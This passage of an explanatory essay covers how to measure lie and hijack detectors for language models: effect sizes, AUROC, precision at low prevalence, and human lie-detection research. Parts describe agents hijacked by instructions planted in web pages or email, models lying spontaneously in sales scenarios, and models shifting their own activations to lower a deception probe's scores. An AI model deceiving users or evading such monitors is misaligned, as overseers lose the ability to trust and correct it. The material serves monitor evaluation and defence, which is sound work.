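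Some papers, such as *Systematic review of candidate prognostic factors for falling in older adults*, also call the unweighted version the "pooled standard deviation". Readers can compute either version if a study reports the mean, standard deviation and count for each group.

### How uncertain d is when lies are few

Jung and Aloe also give the usual approximation for the sampling variance of d:

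var(d) ≈ (n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂) + d² / [2(n₁ + n₂ − 2)].

The standard error is the square root of this. *Overcoming the matched-sample bottleneck* explains that the first term comes from uncertainty about the difference between the means and the second from uncertainty about the pooled standard deviation. The first term equals 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, so it depends mostly on the size of the smaller class.

Suppose a test with 20 lies and 2,000 honest outputs gives a d of 2. The first term is 0.0505 and the second 0.0010, so the standard error is 0.227 and the 95% interval runs from about 1.56 to 2.44. If the scores form two equally wide bell curves, that interval corresponds to a true positive rate between 22% and 55% at a false positive rate of 1%. The next table gives the same calculation for other counts.

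| Lies | Honest outputs | 95% interval for d | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 1.56 to 2.44 | 22% to 55% |
| 20 | 200,000 | 1.56 to 2.44 | 22% to 54% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 1.84 to 2.16 | 31% to 43% |
| 1,010 | 1,010 | 1.89 to 2.11 | 33% to 41% |

Collecting a hundred times as many honest outputs hardly narrows the interval. A balanced test with 59 outputs of each class would estimate d about as precisely as the 2,020 outputs in the first row. The extra honest outputs still help in setting a strict threshold.

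The approximation assumes equal spreads, and it can be badly wrong when the smaller class has more variable scores. If the detector from the first table, whose dishonest scores have a standard deviation of 3, is tested on 20 lies and 2,000 honest outputs, the formula gives a standard error of 0.23. But the mean score of the 20 lies alone has a standard error of 3/√20, or 0.67, which becomes about 0.65 when divided by the pooled standard deviation of 1.04. The formula's interval would be almost three times too narrow. A safer method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the honest and dishonest scores separately and recomputes the statistic each time.

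AUROC has the same weakness, although its expected value doesn't depend on the class mix. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, scored random predictions 100 times at each of many class ratios, from 99:1 to 1:99. The average AUROC stayed near 0.5, but in the most imbalanced sets the above-average runs were about 0.25 too high, so a detector that guesses at random could easily score 0.75. We would expect this deviation from a test set with a single example of the rare class, because random scores are equally likely to place that example at any rank.

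### From prevalence to precision

Even if a researcher knew a detector's score distributions exactly, the share of its alarms that are correct would still depend on how common lies are. Out of N outputs, πN are dishonest and the monitor flags πN × TPR of them. Of the (1 − π)N honest outputs, it flags (1 − π)N × FPR. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels:

precision = π·TPR / [π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR].

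By Bayes' rule, a monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, depends on how common lies are. A monitor with a d of 3, whose scores for lies and honest outputs form bell curves of equal width, can catch 75% of lies while flagging 1% of honest outputs. If lies and honest outputs are equally common, its precision is 0.75/0.76, or 99%. If one output in a thousand is a lie, then 100,000 outputs contain 100 lies, of which the monitor flags 75. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest outputs, so only 75 of its 1,074 alarms, or 7%, are correct.

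The rule is easier to apply mentally in odds form. The odds that an alarm is correct equal the odds that an output is a lie, multiplied by TPR/FPR. For this monitor, TPR/FPR is 75, so most alarms are false whenever fewer than one output in 76 is a lie. At a stricter threshold, also shown in the table, the same detector catches 46% of lies and flags 0.1% of honest outputs.

| Prevalence | Precision at 1% FPR | Precision at 0.1% FPR |
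|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 89% | 98% |
| 1% | 43% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 7% | 32% |
| 0.01% | 0.7% | 4% |

Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector, because intrusions are so rare. The arithmetic above shows the same effect for lie detectors. With one lie per thousand outputs and a false positive rate of 1%, raising the true positive rate from 75% to 100% increases precision only from 7% to 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1%, while still catching 75% of lies, would increase precision to 43%.

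### Detectors for hijacked agents

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measured this effect on detectors for language-model agents that call tools such as mail clients and payment services. An attacker can hijack such an agent by planting instructions in a web page or email that it reads. The detectors score the record of each finished session and flag suspicious sessions for an analyst, so each alarm refers to a whole session. The target is hijacking rather than lying, but the calculation from scores to alarms is the same.

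Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors mainly on 831 attacked and 825 harmless sessions from a synthetic benchmark called AgentDrift. One detector was a logistic regression on which tools the agent called and on ten features of its behaviour, such as the number of steps. They set its threshold on training data so that it flagged 80% of the attacked sessions there. On the test set, its AUROC was 0.879, and it flagged 77.1% of the attacked sessions and 19.2% of the harmless ones. About half of the test sessions were attacked, so about 80% of its alarms were correct. If only 2% of sessions were attacked, its precision would be 0.076. It would raise about 203 alarms per thousand sessions, of which 15 would be real.

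The precision also depended on which harmless sessions the test included. About 27% of them were "hard negatives", which are difficult to tell from attacks. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of the hard ones. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard. With only ordinary harmless sessions, prevalence would have to fall to about 0.6% for precision to be as low as 0.039.

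AUROC doesn't depend on how many honest outputs there are, but both AUROC and d depend on what kind they are. If a lie detector's test set has few honest outputs that resemble lies, every separation statistic will look better than it would on traffic with many of them, and correcting for prevalence can't fix this.

Two detectors with nearly the same AUROC can also differ widely in precision. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a released prompt for having a language model judge whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. On recorded sessions from another benchmark, AgentDojo, it had an AUROC of 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The released rule flags a session if the judge model rejects any step. With Llama it flagged 17.3% of harmless sessions, which implies a precision of 0.096 at 2% prevalence. With Claude it flagged 3.8%,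 which implies a precision of 0.320, although the interval runs from 0.203 to 0.591. On AgentDrift, Llama had the higher precision, 0.073 compared with 0.054 for Claude. AlignmentCheck kept its ranking ability on AgentDojo, but none of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift ranked the AgentDojo sessions better than chance.

Published tests rarely show how unequal numbers affect a detector's results. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

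### The precision-recall curve

A precision-recall curve plots precision against the true positive rate, which this literature calls recall, for every threshold. The area under it, the AUPRC, is usually computed by setting the threshold at the score of each dishonest output in turn and averaging the resulting precisions. For the ten responses scored by the invented probe, the four precisions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/7, which average 0.83. The AUROC for these responses is also 0.83, by coincidence.

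Now suppose the test set had ten copies of each honest response, giving 60 honest scores and 4 dishonest ones. Every honest response that outscores a dishonest one then counts ten times, so the precisions become 1, 1, 3/13 and 4/34, and the AUPRC falls to 0.59. The AUROC stays at 0.83 because each dishonest response still outscores the same fraction of honest ones.

The AUPRC of random guessing also changes with the class mix, because it equals the prevalence of positive cases, while its AUROC is always 0.5. Hermary and colleagues cite an image benchmark where anomalies make up 90% of the test set, so random guessing has an AUPRC of 0.90. They also compared a balanced test set with one in which only 5% of cases are positive. AUPRC was lower on the second set, by at least 0.2 for most combinations of true positive and true negative rates and by up to 0.4 for some.

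### The dispute over AUROC

Many researchers consider AUPRC the better measure when one class is rare. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The relationship between Precision-Recall and ROC curves*, wrote that precision-recall curves are more informative on highly skewed data. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, made the case at length for biologists. In one of their examples, a classifier finds 60% of the positives and wrongly flags 40% of the negatives. Its precision falls from 0.6 with 10 of each to 0.33 with 5 positives and 15 negatives, although its true positive rate, false positive rate and accuracy stay the same. They concluded that ROC plots can mislead, because readers see a low false positive rate and assume that most flagged items are positives. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing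 metrics, still gives similar advice.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that this criticism mistakes a property of the data for a flaw in the ROC curve. They simulated three classifiers of different quality on 10,000 cases each, with positives and negatives in ratios of 1:1, 1:9 and 1:99. Each classifier's median AUROC was the same at every ratio, while its AUPRC changed drastically. The same point on one ROC curve corresponded to a precision of 0.87 at 1:9 and 0.39 at 1:99. They argue that the ROC curve doesn't hide precision, because anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate it from the true and false positive rates.

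That reply is correct about the curve but less convincing about the area under it, because nobody can recover an operating point from an AUROC. This can matter when two detectors' ROC curves cross, because only then can the ROC and precision-recall curves disagree about which detector is better. Davis and Goadrich proved that one detector's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere if and only if its precision-recall curve is too.

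The two invented detectors with clustered scores have ROC curves that cross. At one lie per thousand outputs, no threshold gives the detector with the high-scoring honest cluster (AUROC 0.95) a precision above 2%. The detector that misses half the lies (AUROC 0.75) can reach 94% precision while catching 49% of the lies. The second detector is better for this use despite its lower AUROC, and it would have the higher AUPRC at that prevalence. For such cases, Richardson and colleagues recommend looking at the ROC curves and comparing areas only over the range of low false positive rates.

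McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out exactly how the two areas differ. Put the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen dishonest output, and write "flag rate" for the share of all outputs above it. Then

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / flag rate).

Dividing by the flag rate gives false alarms more weight at strict thresholds, where the monitor flags few responses. McDermott and colleagues proved that swapping any wrongly ordered pair of neighbouring scores raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises AUPRC more if the pair is near the top. Swapping either of the two such pairs in the ten responses raises AUROC from 0.83 to 0.875. AUPRC rises by 0.063 if the higher pair (1.2 and 0.8) is swapped and by 0.024 if the lower pair (−0.3 and −0.6) is.

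The choice between AUROC and AUPRC should therefore depend on which mistakes matter more. McDermott and colleagues reject the rule that AUPRC is the better measure when positives are rare. They recommend AUROC when the eventual use is unknown or when misses are worse than false positives, and AUPRC when false positives are much worse than misses and only the top candidates get an expensive follow-up. In a search of more than 1.5 million papers, they found 424 that stated the rule. Of these, 167 cited no source, and 135 of the rest cited only papers that don't make the claim.

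They also found that when a test set mixes groups with different prevalence, selecting models by AUPRC can favour the group with more positives. In simulations with one group at 5% positives and another at 1%, choosing changes that raised the overall AUPRC mainly improved ranking in the 5% group, and in one version made it worse in the 1% group. Choosing by AUROC improved ranking in both groups. Similarly, a developer who picks a lie detector by its AUPRC on a mixture of tasks could favour one that works on tasks where lies are common.

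AUROC does not depend on prevalence, which is a clear advantage when comparing detectors across data with different class mixes. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri et al., 2026) compared how well detectors find factual errors in five languages. The models made many more errors in languages such as Bengali than in English, so AUPRC would have risen with the error rate even if the detectors had ranked answers equally well. But for the same reason, equal AUROCs in two languages do not show whether users would see equally reliable alarms in both.

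Another objection to AUPRC in lie detection is that researchers usually choose the proportion of lies in the test set, so the result reflects a proportion that a monitor is unlikely to encounter in deployment. A fraud dataset, by contrast, may contain the same proportion of fraud that a bank sees.

### Restating results at another prevalence

Some researchers divide AUPRC by prevalence to try to remove the effect of prevalence. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) does this for probes that detect mistaken tool calls in language models with different error rates. Richardson and colleagues showed that the adjusted value still depends on prevalence. For example, a perfect detector has an AUPRC of 1, so its adjusted value is 5 for a model that errs on 20% of calls and 20 for one that errs on 5%. Yeats and colleagues report that probes on larger models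 scored higher, by about 2 in adjusted AUPRC and 0.06 in AUROC. Different error rates could explain part of the gap in adjusted AUPRC, but not the gap in AUROC.

A better method is to choose a prevalence and recompute precision for it. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, do this by giving each false positive a weight. If the test set has prevalence π and the target is π₀, then

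precision at π₀ = TP / (TP + w·FP), with w = π(1 − π₀) / [π₀(1 − π)],

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. This is Bayes' rule again, written in counts. For the ten responses with a threshold of 0, TP is 3, FP is 2 and π is 0.4. For a target prevalence of 1%, w is 66, so precision falls from 60% to 3/(3 + 132), or 2.2%. Averaging the reweighted precisions over the lies gives an AUPRC for the target prevalence.

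Siblini and colleagues advise choosing a target share of positives that suits the task rather than the conventional 50%. On four datasets with under 1% positives, the measures reweighted to a 50% target ranked models more like AUROC than like the original measures. The measures also disagreed more on those datasets, often about which model was best. Across several hundred mostly balanced datasets, even the two measures that agreed least had an average rank correlation of 0.81.

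Discarding dishonest outputs instead of reweighting, until the test set has the target prevalence, loses some of the scarcer data. Abbasi and colleagues discarded outputs in an earlier version of their study, and the interval for their logistic regression's AUPRC at 2% prevalence was 2.46 times as wide as with reweighting. With reweighting, that detector's AUPRC was 0.523 at 10% prevalence, 0.232 at 2% and 0.156 at 1%, while its AUROC was 0.879 at all three.

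Reweighting can't reveal false alarms that are too rare to appear in the test. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors, which reads the full text of a session, flagged 76% of the attacked sessions and none of the 825 harmless ones. This was largely because the benchmark's generator used a different template for each type of session. Even a detector with a false positive rate of about 0.4% could produce no false alarms in 825 sessions. At 2% prevalence, precision would then be at least 77%, but at one attack per thousand sessions, it could be as low as about 15%.

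## What research on human lie detection shows about mean differences

Psychologists who study human lie detection often show that liars and truth-tellers differ on average, and describe this difference as a way to tell them apart. The data behind one such claim were public, so other researchers could test whether the difference was large enough to classify single cases.

### A claim about unconscious lie detection

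Ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney (2014), in *Some Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection*, showed participants videos of suspects in a mock crime. Half of the suspects had stolen a $100 bill, but all denied it. When participants said directly who was lying, they were right 49.6% of the time, no better than guessing. In a second task, they sorted words such as "deceitful" and "honest" into the categories "lie" and "truth". Before each word, a suspect's photo flashed too briefly for them to notice. If participants had unconsciously registered who was lying, a liar's photo should have helped them sort words about lying faster.

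The 66 participants responded an average of 4.4 milliseconds faster when the photo and the word matched. The difference was statistically significant (t(65) = 2.22, p = 0.03), with a Cohen's d of 0.27. Ten Brinke and colleagues concluded that people make "accurate unconscious assessments" of liars, and the BBC told readers in a headline to trust their instinct.

Franz and von Luxburg (2014), in *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy*, argued that if the unconscious assessments were accurate, the reaction times should reveal on each trial whether the photo and the word matched. They tried three ways of setting a threshold, separately for each participant:

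- The participant's median reaction time, which they proved is the best threshold if the two kinds of trial are equally common and their times form equally wide bell curves. This was right on 50.6% of trials.
- A threshold fitted to a random half of the trials and tested on the other half, which was right on 49.3%.
- Whichever threshold worked best on all the trials, chosen with the answers known. This overstates what a threshold could do on new trials, and it was right on 53.7%.

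Ten Brinke and colleagues had themselves described an accuracy of 54%, the usual figure for people's conscious judgments, as "detection incompetence".

The standard deviation of a participant's reaction times averaged 146.5 ms, so a gap of 4.4 ms gives a d of only 0.03 for single trials. For two normal distributions with equal standard deviations, the best balanced accuracy at that d is Φ(0.015), or 50.6%, which the median threshold achieved.

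An investigator would want to classify the suspect rather than a single trial, and could pool many reaction times to the same photo. Franz and von Luxburg considered such pooling in the 2015 *Psychological Science* version of their critique. The times for liars and truth-tellers overlapped too much for good classification, no matter how they grouped the trials. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Response Times Do Not Imply Accurate Unconscious Lie Detection*, ten Brinke and colleagues declined an invitation to reply and hoped that methodologists would find better ways to compare conscious and unconscious classification.

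The data do not rule out a small unconscious advantage. *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming* (Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up that Franz and von Luxburg co-wrote, gives a 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.23 for the difference in d′ between the two tasks. At the upper end, accuracy would be roughly 55% in the unconscious task if it were 50% in the conscious task.

### Why averaging makes d larger

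The study's d of 0.27 is nine times the single-trial value because it describes averages. The average of n independent measurements has a standard deviation √n times smaller than that of a single measurement. Each participant completed about 180 trials of each kind, so the spread shrinks in steps:

| Quantity | Standard deviation | 4.4 ms in these units |
|---|---|---|
| One reaction time | 146.5 ms | 0.03 |
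| One participant's average over 180 trials | 146.5/√180 = 10.9 ms | 0.40 |
| The difference between that participant's two averages | 10.9 × √2 = 15.4 ms | 0.28 |
| The average difference over 66 participants | 15.4/√66 = 1.9 ms | 2.3 |

The gap is 4.4 ms in every row. The third row corresponds to the reported d of 0.27 and the last to the reported t of 2.22. The calculated values differ slightly from the reported ones because the calculation treats trials as independent and the effect as the same for everyone.

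If participants' average differences follow a bell curve, a d of 0.27 means that about 61% of participants were faster overall on matching pairs. With four times as many trials per participant, d would have roughly doubled, even though each reaction time would have been no more informative.

*Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) shows this growth in data from 1,020 people who each responded to 420 words. People responded about 16 ms faster when they had first seen a related string of letters. For single responses, d was 0.087. With each person's responses averaged, d was 0.19 for 20 words, 0.39 for 80 and 0.77 for 320. Using 16 times as many words made d about four times as large, as expected if d grows with the square root of the number of words. Brysbaert and Stevens warn that researchers who combine published effect sizes need to know how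 many observations went into each average.

Meyen and colleagues worked out how to go back from a published t to the separation of single trials. Leaving out a correction for small samples, their formula is

single-trial d′ ≈ (t/√N) × √(4/K + q²),

where N is the number of participants and K is the number of trials each completed. The term q² measures how much the true effect varies between people, relative to the variance of single trials. For the lie detection study, t/√N is 0.27 and K is about 360. If the effect is the same for everyone, q² is 0 and the formula gives 0.03. The largest value of q² that Meyen and colleagues consider plausible, 0.0225, gives 0.05.

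They also repeated the reaction-time part of a 1998 experiment by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, in which a hidden number affects how fast people classify a visible one. Their 24 participants were 12 ms faster when the numbers matched, with a t of 4.95. Dividing t by √24 gives a d of about 1.0 across participants, which is large by Cohen's benchmarks. Yet on single trials, the reaction times had a d′ of 0.25 and classified 55% of them correctly. When participants tried to classify the hidden numbers directly, their d′ was 0.26. The significant difference in reaction times was therefore not evidence that the unconscious response contained more information than the direct classifications.

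Meyen and colleagues then reanalysed 15 influential studies that had claimed such an advantage in 44 comparisons. They found a significant advantage in 8, a significant disadvantage in 1 and no significant difference in 35, even though their choices favoured the original claims. Many of those 35 comparisons are inconclusive rather than evidence of equality. Dehaene's original experiment, for instance, had only a 46% chance of detecting a true difference in d′ between 0 and 0.25.

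Sporer and Ulatowska (2021), in *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection*, think it is too soon to dismiss indirect lie detection, but agree that significant differences on indirect measures do not imply that statements are classified correctly. They recommend having another group of raters classify each statement, and describing rating-scale results as differences between lies and truths rather than as accuracy.

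For a language-model monitor, d should be based on scores for the same unit that the monitor flags. A probe that averages a response's token scores before applying its threshold gains a real advantage, because it has all of those tokens when it decides. But if a researcher averages the scores of 100 responses to each prompt and computes d from those averages, d could be up to ten times its value for single responses, even though the monitor would still have to judge each response separately.

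### Reporting overlap instead of d

Satchell (2023), in *Discriminability in deception detection is not d*, proposes that deception researchers report the overlap between the distributions for truth-tellers and liars, because an interviewer sees one person on one occasion. In an invented example, truth-tellers smile 20 times on average (SD = 16) and liars smile 25 times (SD = 11). With 60 people in each group, the difference is just significant (p = 0.048) and d is 0.37. The overlap is 0.78, and Satchell concludes that smiling is probably not a useful sign of lying.

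That conclusion is right, but Satchell is too pessimistic in reading overlap as the share of cases that nobody can tell apart. In *Measuring Distribution Similarities Between Samples*, Pastore and Calcagnì (2019) explain that overlap can be read as the sum of the two classes' error rates under a rule that assigns each case to the class with the higher curve at its score. An overlap of 0.78 therefore means an average error rate of 39%, so the best rule is right 61% of the time. In another of Satchell's examples, d is 3, for which the equal-spread formula gives an overlap of 0.13. (Satchell's paper also prints 0.26 and 0.19 for the same example.) Satchell suggests reporting that the cue discriminates 87% of cases, but the best threshold would classify 93% correctly.

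The overlap between two distributions can show a difference even when d is 0. Satchell describes a behaviour with the same mean in truth-tellers and liars, but a standard deviation of 5 in truth-tellers and 1 in liars, perhaps because liars control themselves more tightly. Two normal curves with the same mean and these standard deviations share an area of about 0.35 (Satchell gives 0.19). A rule that treats anyone within 1.8 points of the mean as a liar would catch 93% of liars and wrongly accuse 29% of truth-tellers.

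Satchell also suggests that, before collecting data, researchers set the largest overlap they would accept, preferably in a public registration. This prevents them from deciding afterwards that whatever separation they found is enough. Researchers would justify their own limits, and Satchell uses 0.20 as an illustration. For two equally wide bell curves, an overlap of 0.20 requires a d of about 2.6. Researchers would also need to choose the estimation method in advance, because the method can change the result. On one set of 81 exam scores, Pastore and Calcagnì obtained an overlap of 0.91 from the formula for bell curves and 0.66 from smoothed versions of the actual distributions.

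Even a well-estimated overlap doesn't give an interviewer a cutoff for judging who is lying. In the smiling example, an interviewer using the best single cutoff, about 15 smiles, would catch 82% of liars but also wrongly accuse 63% of truth-tellers. For the example with a d of 3, about how often people correct themselves, Satchell adds cutoffs separately, treating four or more corrections as suggesting truth, none as suggesting a lie, and one to three as ambiguous. If the counts follow the two bell curves, about half of all statements fall in the ambiguous range, despite the overlap of 0.13.

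Overlap also gives equal weight to false accusations and missed lies. Two of the invented detectors with a d_a of 2 have mirror-image curves, so both have an overlap of 0.27. In the first, scores for lies are twice as spread out as scores for honest outputs, and in the second the reverse is true. Both would pass or fail any limit on overlap together, although the first catches far more lies at a strict threshold.

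### Automated detection of human lies

Studies of automated lie detection usually report classification accuracy, so readers don't have to infer from average differences how well single statements can be classified. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results for 3,653 models from studies that appeared up to the end of 2025. The models classified people's written or transcribed statements as truthful or deceptive. Their pooled accuracy was 74.4% (95% interval 71.2% to 77.4%) for equal numbers of truthful and deceptive statements.

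Loconte and colleagues convert effect sizes from earlier reviews to accuracy with the formula Φ(g/2), where g is Hedges' version of d. For example, single verbal cues with a g of 0.26 correspond to an accuracy of 55.2%. By the same formula, an accuracy of 74.4% corresponds to a d of about 1.3. That is well above Cohen's benchmark for a large effect, but if the scores for lies and truths formed two equally wide bell curves, a detector with this d would catch only about 16% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%.

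Part of the measured separation may have little to do with lying. Only 12% of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. About a quarter used genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and fake ones written by paid crowdworkers, so a model could score well by recognising the source. Models tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on had a predicted accuracy 4.7 percentage points lower than models cross-validated within one dataset.

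Accuracy also depends on the class mix. Loconte and colleagues' regression predicts an accuracy of 77.0% when the larger class makes up 60% of the statements, and 83.6% when it makes up 90%. Always choosing the larger class would be right 60% and 90% of the time. So although the models' predicted accuracy rises, it goes from 17 points above this baseline to about 6 points below it. These predictions come from a trend fitted across different datasets, not from testing one detector at several mixes.

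If a detector's scores for truthful statements and lies form equally wide bell curves with a d of 1.3, a threshold halfway between the two means gives an accuracy of about 74%, whatever the proportion of lies. When 90% of statements are truthful, the threshold that maximises accuracy gives nearly 91%. The detector then flags about 1% of truthful statements and catches about 15% of lies.

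## How language-model studies use effect sizes and score histograms

Researchers who test deception probes usually report AUROC. When they compute Cohen's d, they often do so for purposes other than comparing a probe's scores on honest and dishonest outputs, such as testing a rival explanation of what the probe detects or measuring a model's ability to shift its own score. They also use related ratios to compare layers.

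### Testing an explanation

Earlier research had found that when language models lie, their next-token probabilities are more spread out (higher in entropy). A deception probe might therefore be detecting uncertainty rather than dishonesty. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested this on four of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Kumar used three datasets: factual questions with an instruction to answer honestly or falsely, role-play scenarios, and statements that contradict the model's own belief. Kumar measured entropy at the probe's layer by converting the activations there into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the model's last.

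| Model | Entropy d: facts | Entropy d: role-play | Entropy d: beliefs | Probe AUROC, facts | Mean probe AUROC, eight styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.04 | 0.11 | −0.98 | 0.999 | 0.652 |
| 4B | 0.47 | 0.14 | −0.61 | 0.998 | 0.759 |
| 12B | −0.12 | −0.04 | 0.34 | 0.999 | 0.609 |
| 27B | −0.30 | 0.34 | −0.67 | 1.000 | 0.485 |

A positive d means that deceptive responses had higher entropy. Six of the twelve values are positive and six are negative, so the predicted difference isn't there. Cohen's d suits this question because the hypothesis predicts the sign of a difference in means. The values also look correctly calculated, because the t statistics are about ten times as large as the d values, as they should be with 200 responses per class.

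Even the largest difference in entropy is too small to explain the probe's performance. If the two entropy distributions were equally wide bell curves, a d of −0.98 would mean that ranking responses by entropy, lowest first, gives an AUROC of 0.76. The probe's AUROC on the same data was almost 1. Kumar also removed the variation in activations that correlated with entropy, which lowered the probe's AUROC by at most 0.004.

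A large d can be weaker evidence for an explanation than it looks if the way the groups are defined partly determines the size of d. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) studied factual errors that models make despite giving the correct answer a substantial probability. A model may divide that probability among several first tokens, such as "Saint" and "St" for Saint Basil's Cathedral, and a token from a wrong answer can then be the most likely. In one 9-billion-parameter model, the likeliest token for the correct answer had an average probability of 0.26 in 128 such errors and 0.78 in 840 correct answers, which gives a d of 2.98. Across 18 models, the median size of d was 1.93.

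Part of this gap exists because the models always chose the most probable token. A token for the correct answer could therefore have a probability above 0.5 only if the model chose it. The d value describes how the two groups differ, but it doesn't measure how well anyone could predict errors without knowing the right answer.

### What the Gemma probes detected

Kumar's probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on the factual questions but may not have been detecting lies. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The probes separated these failed lies from honest responses as well as they separated successful lies, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 respectively for the 4B model. Kumar concludes that the probes detect that the model is under an instruction to deceive, whether or not it lies.

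*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) similarly reports that probes separated honest from deceptive instructions even when the inserted responses stated nothing true or false. The paper also gives a formula for how often the label "instructed to deceive" agrees with actual lying. With equal numbers of both instructions, the agreement rate is the average of the share of honest responses under the honest instruction and the share of lies under the deceptive one. Kumar's 27B model lied about 62% of the time when instructed to deceive. If it never lied under the honest instruction, a perfect detector of instructions would correctly identify whether it lied only about 81% of the time.

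Kumar next added a style to both instructions, such as answering like a pirate or a five-year-old. The probes, trained on plain responses, did much worse (last column of the table). For the 27B model, AUROC was between 0.43 and 0.54 in every style. Kumar attributes this to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which removes the surface cues the probes had learned.

Training on plain responses and four of the styles appeared to solve the problem. Mean AUROC on the other four styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the collapse.

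But the 27B probe had also moved from layer 27 to layer 34. A probe trained only on plain responses averaged 0.921 on those four styles at layer 34, compared with 0.485 at layer 27. At layer 34, varied training therefore raised the average from 0.921 to 0.983. The 4B model's averages on the same four styles without style training also differ between the two experiments (0.78 and 0.92), and Kumar offers the change of layer as an explanation only for the 27B model. Varied training helped, but these results don't show that it accounts for most of the recovery.

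### Measuring a shift in scores

If a model could control its own activations, it might be able to evade a probe. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) asked four models to repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns and maximise a score they received after each turn. The score came from a probe for sentiment, moral acceptability or truth. Higher probe outputs earned higher scores in one condition, and lower outputs did in another. Cohen's d measured the gap between the average final probe outputs in these two conditions, relative to the variation among sentences.

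Aoki and colleagues had to compare the two conditions because the middle-layer sentiment probe's output rose over the turns even with random feedback. They ran 120 tests, half on probe outputs and half on the models' own judgments of the sentences. They found 45 significant effects in the predicted direction, but every d was below 0.5. When they told the models that the score came from a probe on their activations, the largest d was 0.25.

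Many small effects could be statistically significant because the tests compared matched pairs. If outputs in the two conditions correlate at 0.9 across 256 sentences, a d of 0.1 gives a t statistic of 3.6. Aoki and colleagues were right to report the ordinary d.

A small d is good for monitoring here because it means the model could hardly move its score, whereas a small d between honest and dishonest outputs would mean a poor detector. But even a small shift can matter at a strict threshold. Suppose a detector has a d of 3 and its scores form two equally wide bell curves. If a model could lower the scores of all its lies by a quarter of a standard deviation, the detector would catch 66% of them instead of 75% at a 1% false positive rate.

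### Ranking within scenarios

When test responses come from different prompts, a probe can rank them well by detecting differences between the prompts. In *Caught and Corrected*, Glover tested models in 48 scenarios that gave them a reason to deceive but didn't instruct them to, such as answering questions about a defective product as a sales assistant. A language model graded about 6,900 responses for deception. The probe's direction was the difference between the average activations for deceptive and non-deceptive responses.

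Glover compared each deceptive response only with honest responses to the same scenario. The resulting AUROCs were 0.84, 0.97 and 0.92 for Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and 0.92 for Llama-3.3-70B. Glover tested the direction on scenarios not used to construct it.

An invented example shows why the restriction matters. In scenario A, 90 of 100 responses are deceptive, and in scenario B, 10 of 100 are. A probe gives every response in A a score of 1 and every response in B a score of 0, so its scores depend only on the scenario. Pooling the responses gives 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of one deceptive and one honest response. The deceptive response scores higher in 8,100 pairs, ties in 1,800 and scores lower in 100, for an AUROC of 0.90. Within each scenario every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. More generally, comparing responses from the same scenario cancels anything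 that the scenario adds equally to all its scores.

A probe's scores can still separate the responses for reasons other than deception, for example if deceptive responses are longer. Glover found that length alone gave within-scenario AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.68, and that adjusting for length changed the probe's AUROCs little. A probe on the last token of the prompt, before the response began, was near chance, with AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.59.

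A within-scenario AUROC is good evidence that a probe responds to something about deception, but it can overstate how well a monitor with one threshold for all scenarios would work. Suppose d is 2 within every scenario, but the average score varies between scenarios with a standard deviation twice as large as the one within each scenario. If all the distributions are bell curves and lies are equally common in every scenario, AUROC is 0.92 within scenarios but 0.74 overall. At a 1% false positive rate, a single threshold catches about 8% of lies, compared with 37% if each scenario had its own threshold.

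Hollinsworth and colleagues used paired AUROC to test the detectors that selected responses for expert checking. This is the chance that a deceptive response scores above the truthful response to the same example. They chose it because models lie spontaneously only in some scenarios, and those scenarios may be unusual. Separation was almost perfect for lies that followed an instruction but slight for spontaneous lies.

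Only 122 of the 70-billion-parameter model's 2,928 deceptive test responses were spontaneous lies, so this failure would barely affect an overall AUROC. If the detector ranked instructed lies perfectly and spontaneous lies with an AUROC of 0.6, its overall AUROC would still be 0.98.

### Fisher's ratio and the comparison of layers

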